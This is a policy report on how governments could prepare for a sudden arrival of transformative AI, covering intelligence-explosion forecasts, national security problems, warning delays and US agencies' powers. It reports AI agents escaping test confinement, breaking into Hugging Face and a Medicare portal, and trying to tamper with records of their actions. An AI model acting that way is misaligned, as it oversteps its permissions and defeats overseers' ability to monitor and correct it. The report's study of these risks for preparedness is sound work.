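# Government preparedness for a sudden arrival of transformative AI amid international rivalry

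## What would a sudden arrival of transformative AI demand of governments?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable systems, and several say they aim to automate most skilled mental work, including their own research. Governments have so far dealt with AI much as they deal with other technologies, through laws, agencies and treaties that take years to set up. Researchers who study government preparedness for AI ask what governments would need to have ready if the technology advanced faster than these measures could be put in place.

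Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most mental work, though researchers dispute where the threshold lies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set it at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, a series from the American policy research organisation RAND, set it at human-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks and add that the threshold may be unknowable. The dispute matters less to governments than it might seem, because AI does not have to be AGI to be transformative. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, security and society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A system that was superhuman at breaking into computer networks and mediocre at everything else would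 not be AGI under any of these definitions, but it could still upset a military balance.

Preparedness means the authority, people, plans and tools that a government puts in place before a crisis for use during one. Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a dangerous or decisive capability and the moment someone has to act. In this report, an arrival is sudden when the warning time is shorter than the time a government needs to get the authority and staff to respond.

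### How AI research by AI could shorten the warning

The main reason to expect short warning is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent treatment. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI systems take over research tasks, the effective research workforce grows and produces better systems. Those systems join the research almost at once, because better software, unlike better chips, does not have to wait for factories.

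Parts of the loop already exist. Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, and that the share of research work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

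The loop speeds up if the growth in research labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and dies away if it doesn't. Under full automation, the research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, *A*. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labour and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Averages from historical data put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, by which point software would improve as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at the present pace.

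The shape of that curve matters more to a government than its end point. On the same numbers, the first four doublings take a year, the remaining five take less than five months, and the ninth alone takes about two weeks. An agency that spent the first year watching and drafting proposals would have less than five months left to deal with more than half of the doublings.

This assumes full automation, a stable *r* and no other bottleneck, and each assumption is open to doubt. The central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the 90 per cent interval reaches well below 1, where progress fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew alongside software, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Experiments need computing power, some kinds of training data are running short, and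 a large training run can take three months or more regardless of the researcher's ability. Chan and colleagues concede most of this and call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models on a benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. These findings have large caveats. Infobae's *Anthropic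 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to say by how much. A doubled pace is well short of an explosion, but it does mean that AI has begun to accelerate AI research in at least one company.

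### Five national security problems

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, presented a test case to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could instantly supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, groups the difficulties into five categories.

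The first is the "wonder weapon", a capability that gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that a single strike disables the enemy's means of striking back. Nobody has shown that such a strike is possible, but a defence ministry would still have to judge, perhaps within weeks, whether a new model had made one possible for its own forces or a rival's.

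The second problem, which Mitre calls systemic shifts, is slower and in some ways harder to see. AI could change what makes a military strong, for instance by shifting the advantage between forces that hide and forces that search. A country that relies on concealed mobile missile launchers would lose much of its security if AI allowed a rival to find them in satellite images. Such shifts could happen without any single breakthrough. Mitre cites the historical finding that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. Preparedness therefore includes procurement and training as well as emergency planning.

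Third, AI could empower non-experts by acting as a "malicious mentor" that walks them through each step of writing virulent malware or making a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre himself says that knowing how to build such a weapon is still a long way from building it. The time needed for defence also differs from field to field. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

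The fourth problem is artificial entities, meaning systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. In 2025 Mitre could offer only a hypothetical example, a program that escapes its confinement and roams the internet. By the summer of 2026 there was a real, if limited, case. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The extreme form of this problem is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that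 would be hard to contain.

The fifth is instability. States and companies racing for AGI may come into conflict over what they believe about each other, whether or not it is true. A power that thinks its rival is a few months from a wonder weapon has a motive to strike, or threaten to strike, while it still can, and that motive is just as strong if the belief is wrong.

The list is useful mainly because the problems would arise at the same time, and progress on one can make another worse, as Mitre has stressed in remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that putting all advanced development into a single project might relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety but would also give extraordinary power to whoever ran it. Separate plans for each problem are therefore not enough, and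 someone has to be able to weigh the problems against each other. In the spoken version of his testimony, Mitre (2025) asked for contingency plans both for a loss of control and for China unexpectedly getting ahead.

### Many hard decisions in quick succession

Governments would have to deal with more than national security. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would speed up technological progress in general. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total mental labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This barely affects the combined growth rate while the AI share is small, but the rate jumps once the AI share rivals the human share. They think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress would then follow in less than ten years.

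MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed of such a change by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had had only twenty-four hours to decide, the course taken "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

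If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but turn out the same. The trouble is that human thought and the calendars of institutions would not speed up. Their other version of the thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but leaves everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would then face "grand challenges", the paper's term for developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse choices. Some are familiar from Mitre's list, such as new weapons and AI systems that seize control. Others are further from the usual business of a security council, such as whether digital minds have rights, who may claim resources in space, and how to stop a small group from using AI to take over a state.

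The prediction of a century of progress in a decade may well be too strong. Faster analysis would not make drug trials or particle accelerators run ten times faster, and the prediction's proponents accept that progress would be uneven. But their argument about governments does not require such a large speedup, because even a threefold acceleration would put several once-in-a-generation decisions into one term of office.

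### Could later AI systems do the preparing?

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise an obvious objection to their own argument. On this view, the sensible course is to work on alignment now and leave other preparation until later. If superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) is badly misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, it will plan far better than any ministry today.

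Some problems are better left until more capable AI can help with them. A government that pays people to search for drug candidates by hand, shortly before AI can do it in bulk, wastes most of the money. It is also too early to write detailed rules for technologies that would come late in an AI-driven transition, such as advanced nanotechnology, because planners would mostly be guessing.

But the reply works only if the capable and trustworthy adviser arrives before the hard decisions do. A faction could use AI of middling ability, well short of superintelligence, to seize a state, and if it succeeded, it would control the later and better systems. Other opportunities close early because bargaining positions change. While nobody knows who will lead, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, and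 so might agree to share. Once the winner is known, it no longer has that reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and earlier elections and appointments will determine who is in office when the decisions come.

An AI system might draft a sound emergency statute in a minute, but only a legislature can enact it, and only a court can settle what it permits. Politicians with superb advice might act faster than they do now, if they used it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2025 American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best publicly available models, and that leaders already pick their advisers partly for loyalty. The reply also assumes that the AI is aligned, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem.

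The reply therefore reduces what governments need to prepare in advance. They still need to prepare anything that must work before a trusted AI system exists, anything that requires the consent of parties who will later have less reason to give it, and a way to get good AI advice to officials.

### What the forecasts are conditional on

Informed people differ widely on how soon governments might need any of this. The shortest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company would then rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The 2027 forecast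 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that President Trump disagreed.

The group's estimates have shifted considerably in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating coding and then AI research during 2027. In January 2026 the team expected autonomous coding only in the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays an article in The Guardian. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found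 that progress on measurable indicators was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent.

METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance. The repaired model also deserves some caution, because the original missed by so much and they say they have not yet worked out why. Still, the original erred by underestimating the acceleration.

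Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They say that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating research projects that take several months by mid-2028 if the trend since 2024 holds. Their estimate of a year and a half to reach a tenfold pace is counted from full automation, for which they give no date. Because their extrapolation also relies on METR's measurements, it gives the AI Futures Project only limited independent support.

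MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a much longer delay. In 2025 they thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and said it might well begin within a decade. They accepted that training runs could stop growing, that progress in algorithms could slow, and that deep learning, the technique behind present AI, could prove only as important as the personal computer. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, went further and dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, HotNews.ro reports. The scenario's own team put superintelligence at 2034 in its slower forecast of January 2026.

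Forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. An automated AI researcher is much narrower than a system that can do all white-collar work, and researchers have yet to agree on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. A government cannot settle which forecast is right, but it does not need to in order to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison is fair for plans, training and legal drafting, which cost little if the fast forecasts prove wrong. It is weaker for measures that hold back research or give ministers new powers, where, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, delay and abuse are real drawbacks.

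### Capability growth against institutional time

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times during a two-year legislative process, a 64-fold increase. METR measures this length as a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over METR's full series, which goes back to 2019. Chan and colleagues cite about three months for the period since 2024, and in April the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months.

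| Doubling time | Growth in two years | What a 16-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256-fold | about two years of full-time work |
| 4 months | 64-fold | about six months |
| 196.5 days | about 13-fold | about five weeks |

If lawmakers draft a bill for AI systems that can do two days' work, then by the time it takes effect, systems would be able to do five weeks' work at the slowest of these rates and half a year's work at the middle one. Shorter procedures have the same problem if progress accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days.

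Task length is a poor measure of social impact, however. The tests consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, and a system that succeeds half the time is of little use where mistakes are serious. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, let alone of an economy. Customers, regulators and factories add further delays. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, expects the enormous inertia of the real world to hold back full social change, according to HotNews.ro. Task length can also understate the impact. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so long before AI could run a company or a ministry, and a single dangerous skill may call for action while economic statistics still show very little.

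The starting point is also uncertain, because METR calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks in a test, there are few failures left for estimating its limit, so one or two results can shift the estimate a lot. The table therefore multiplies from a value near the limit of reliable measurement. Its last column shows what would follow if the trends continued, which METR's current tests cannot confirm.

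## How would a government find out in time?

The company that trains a new AI model is usually the first to learn what it can do. Its staff run the early tests, keep the logs and decide whom to tell. A warning reaches a president or prime minister only if someone measures the capability correctly, someone at the company understands what the measurement means, the company reports it, and the official who receives the report understands it well enough to pass it on. Each of these steps can fail, and most of them failed during 2026.

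### Where a warning can stop

Developers and outside researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmarks give poor warning. Language models drafted this RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked it. Scores no longer distinguish between models once they approach the maximum. On MMLU, a 2020 exam-style test of 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising ability.

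Those errors make models look better than they are, but an assessment can also miss a danger. A table of indicators in the same report, from April 2026, describes models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously" in fields such as cybersecurity. Three months later, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. The description may have been accurate for the models publicly available in April, but the model that did most of the damage was one OpenAI had not released.

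OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet against the rules around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff linked it to a test of hacking skill and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over an internal service with administrator rights. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were online again. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for responding had not recognised the significance of the agents' messages, and that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

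Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models were behind it, did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. For those three days, OpenAI held the logs that would have identified the attacker but had not made the connection. An office that received reports from both victims and developers might have matched them sooner.

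The Australian case shows that a developer can notice an incident and still be slow to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least four weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

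The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It described a flaw in a server and how an AI model doing routine research had used it to get past access controls on its own. The agency's cybersecurity team spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. That was a sensible response to a bug report, but a prime minister would have cared more about what the model did. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the obvious body to explain the model's behaviour, heard nothing for nine days, and neither did the Prime Minister's office. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

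A warning can take a much shorter route when a specialist body can speak directly to the head of government, bypassing the public inbox and several layers of officials. In late November, experts at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told Prime Minister Andy Burnham directly that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. However, the warning Burnham described was about the general direction of the technology. A single alarming test result is harder to explain to a politician, and advising on how to respond within days is harder still.

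### How long the warnings took in 2026

| Case | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Staff see agents online against the rules, about 26 May | Break-in begins, 11 July | about 46 days |
| | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Agent gets in, 19 June | OpenAI has a written record, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
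| | Written record, by 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | at least 29 days |
| | Email arrives, 10 September | Staff see it, 11 September | about 36 hours |
| | Email arrives, 10 September | Prime Minister's office hears, 19 September | 9 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | Earliest tests involved, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Bot Mutiny gives 84 days between the break-in and the email because it counts from 18 June, the US date of the break-in. Measured in one time zone, the interval was just under 83 days. With the nine days inside the Australian government, word of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

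Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that the Anthropic case became public when the company disclosed that its Claude models had entered three outside organisations' systems during safety tests, after a mistake gave them internet access. Anadolu Agency, a news agency, dated the tests back to April. Information Age notes that Meta reported a similar case in August, also caused by unintended internet access during a test.

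A grave warning might travel faster than these intervals suggest. Nobody found evidence that the Medicare agent had touched patient records, and a company that believed its model could help build a biological weapon would presumably call a minister rather than write to a public inbox. Once OpenAI understood the Hugging Face attack, it moved quickly, telling the victim the day after it detected suspicious activity and the public the day after that. But in May and June staff had taken the same behaviour for an oddity in a test, so a rule that speeds up only the reports that look grave would not have helped.

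The delays also look long compared with how quickly attackers can act. Australia's Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, has claimed that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its first exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, attackers would first exploit a weakness within five days, which is less than the nine days the Prime Minister's office waited to hear about an email that its own government already had.

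### Why use inside the company matters most

Oversight that begins when a model is released would come too late, as the two OpenAI incidents show. A research prototype drove the attack on Hugging Face, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a law that required a government test before release would not have applied to it. The Medicare agent was also internal, and it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

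Models in internal use also tend to be the most capable and the least restrained. Companies switch safeguards off during some tests to see what a model can do at its limit. If AI speeds up AI research, it will do so first inside the companies developing it. A company could develop several generations of improved systems, each helping to build the next, without releasing any of them. Outsiders would then have no public version to test and no customer complaints to read.

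Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on policy grounds. They argue that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists, so governments need trusted access to frontier systems before deployment and people able to assess them. This would be difficult in practice because developers produce far more internal versions and test runs than any inspector could look at. The retrospective review that turned up the Medicare case covered what OpenAI called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Each additional person with access also gives a rival another way to steal the model. A government would have to limit its checks to a few important moments, such as the end of a large training run or the first time a company lets a model work unsupervised on its own research.

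### What outside evaluators can see

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing frontier models for the US government. UK AISI does the same for Britain. Sarma and colleagues think both bodies, along with non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, do part of the independent evaluation that is needed, and want governments and philanthropists to pay for much more of it.

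The American arrangement began as a voluntary one. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after public release. These agreements suit models headed for release better than prototypes with no release date, and they let the company decide when a model is ready for outsiders to see.

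Independent evaluators have sometimes seen more, on terms set by the developers. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, assessed how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but only after it was over. METR came closer to observing a company as it worked when it spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but so much of the evidence was withheld that a minister reading the published findings would have to take the main conclusion largely on trust.

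In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the developer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the signals of May and June as they came in, and might have asked why the test was still running. The pledge's value to a government depends on whether evaluators can speak to officials without the company's permission. If they can't, they improve the company's own judgement, but the government still depends on the company to report. The pledges are also voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them when they become inconvenient.

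### Incident reports as a source of warning

Disclosure of one incident can lead to the discovery of others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it began partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Without that review, the Australian government might still not know about the intrusion, since its own systems had missed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the inquiry to find out why they had, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

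Reports are also more useful when they all go to one place. Burnham told members of parliament that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, an increase no single victim could have seen. It might partly reflect victims who had read the news and were quicker to suspect AI, but a cyber agency would want to investigate either way.

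Australia has gone furthest in drawing lessons from its own case, though it does not yet require incident reporting. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One is that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government will also consider requiring developers to allow independent assessment of their models, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The review sets no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). In the United States, which is at an earlier stage, a White House task force is due to review how the government learns of such incidents.

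How much warning a government gets from a reporting deadline depends on when the deadline period starts. If Australia had given developers three days to report an incident after recording it, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the period of about 54 days before that, when the company did not know about the incident. It also would not have led to reports of the signals at OpenAI in May and June, because the staff who saw them did not think they were looking at a reportable incident. To get warning from events like those, a government would also need to ask for reports of near misses, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its test environment, and employ people who can find the few reports that matter among many dull ones.

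Developers have reasons to stay quiet, because a regulator, plaintiff or competitor can use a prompt report against them. Head Topics reports that Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would reduce the risk from regulators. If the protection is too generous, companies could escape liability for harm just by reporting it, so it makes most sense to protect only the reporting itself and keep companies liable for the underlying harm.

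### Different triggers for security and for jobs

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a planned action. The aim is to decide what counts as serious before anyone is frightened or has money at stake. Sarma and colleagues propose using different evidence to trigger different policies, because a capability can exist in a laboratory long before companies use it widely, and wide use can come well before any effect on wages.

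On security, they recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond once a capability is demonstrated, without waiting for a model to go on sale or for someone to misuse it. Officials should still ask whether the capability changes anything in practice. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but they may gain no overall advantage if defenders can use it to fix the flaws first.

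For labour policy, Sarma and colleagues would wait for effects that statisticians can observe, such as job losses or changes in wages and productivity. Forecasts of unemployment have a poor record, and a government that starts paying for mass retraining too early will train people for the wrong work. Waiting to spend the money is reasonable only if the programmes are already set up. Larger unemployment insurance and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for layoffs before drafting the bill will help the first wave of workers too late. Sarma and colleagues also accept that retraining might not help at all if AI suddenly automated a broad range of mental work, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

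They give two examples of observations that should make planners revise their assumptions: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are more concrete than most proposals, but both would be hard to use today. For the first, two working weeks are about 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's current tests stop being reliable. For the second, Anthropic reported 26 per cent for August, but that figure measures work done with only high-level supervision, which is not quite the same quantity, and the company does the counting itself. If crossing 50 per cent prompted government scrutiny, a developer would have a motive to define "substantially automated" strictly.

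Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires that set off a fixed response. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these results. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts argue about them when the moment comes, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The lack of policy change is good evidence that impressive results alone do not prompt governments to act, but it is weaker evidence against triggers, because no government had tied a plan to those results. Instead of setting off a fixed response, a trigger could require a named official to open a review within days, with access to the developer's logs, and leave the next decision to people who know the circumstances.

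### Why AGI makes a poor trigger

The arrival of AGI would be hard to use as a single large trigger because its definition is disputed. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 2116, 69 years later. Even when the definition is held constant, rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

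Capabilities also grow unevenly. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how difficult the remaining 20 per cent is. A strict definition, under which AI must match human experts at everything, would be coherent, but the trigger would go off only after the system had become expert at attacking computer networks and at AI research, the abilities that worry security officials most.

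When much depends on a definition of AGI, people also have reasons to dispute whether a system meets it. A developer might announce AGI early to attract investors or deny it to avoid regulation, and a government that feared the consequences of acting could find a respected expert to say that the threshold had not been met. Narrow observations can be disputed too, but checking the logs can settle whether an agent left its test environment.

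### False alarms and missed warnings

A more sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. When real dangers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 internal models have a dangerous capability, and that a test detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The test would raise 116 alarms, of which 18 would be real and 98, or about five in six, would be false. A government that halted a company's work after every alarm would soon lose the support it needed to order further halts.

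If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 26 alarms, 16 of them real. But the two tests together would miss about four dangerous models instead of two. It therefore makes sense to match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm could justify a telephone call, an order to preserve the logs and a few days of closer monitoring, and a confirmed alarm could justify stopping the model. In June 2026 a modest first step like this might have been enough, because OpenAI's on-call staff had already linked the alarm to agents using an internal service as a message board.

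There is a respectable case for worrying more about missed warnings than about false alarms, on the same grounds as MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison with home insurance. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and its weaknesses. Badly designed rules burden small companies more than large ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never happens. Taken far enough, the argument would also justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to track trends.

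That is sound advice for spending, but it does not cover how an official should respond to an ambiguous alarm, which depends mostly on how much harm a delay could do. If waiting two days for a second test would do little harm, the official should wait. If the model is already working on the company's own research, or an agent is already loose on the internet, two days may be too long, and it is better to stop the run first and apologise later if the alarm was false.

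## Which American bodies would have to act, and with what powers?

An official who decides to stop a run as a precaution needs the legal power to do so. For most frontier models, that power would have to be American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all US companies, as are the largest cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI models run on. The US government can send agents to their offices and orders to their lawyers on the same day. Other governments can keep a model out of their own markets, but they have little control over what its developer does with it in the US.

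Congress has not passed a law for this kind of emergency. Officials would have to use existing laws on wartime production, foreign enemies, sensitive exports and computer crime, and agree quickly on which one applied.

### Who would decide, advise and enforce

The President would make the biggest decisions. The National Security Council, which includes the heads of the main security departments, would advise him and try to settle disputes between agencies. Other bodies hold most of the expertise and legal powers he would need.

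| Body | What it could do in an AI emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinate what the spy agencies know about foreign AI programmes | Has no power over companies |
| Commerce Department | Test models through CAISI and restrict exports | CAISI depends on developers' cooperation |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Warn and help victims, and order civilian federal agencies to protect their networks | Cannot give such orders to private companies |
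| Justice Department, including the FBI | Search, seize and prosecute | Usually needs a judge and evidence of a crime |
| Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA) | Analyse attacks and act against computers abroad | Has a narrow role inside the country |
| Energy Department | Judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, and lend supercomputers | Has no general power over AI developers |
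| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and sue over deceptive or unfair practices | Cases take months or years |

Congress can approve funding and create new powers, but seldom within days. Some states also have their own AI laws. AI companies would matter most in the first hours, because their engineers have the logs and can switch a model off without anyone's permission.

On 13 October 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Justice Department task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before bringing AI-related charges, unless public safety is in immediate danger or evidence might disappear. The department's memorandum, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence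 Task Force*, focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. A model that acts against its developer's wishes fits poorly into these categories, because there may be no human culprit to charge.

### The Super Intelligence Force

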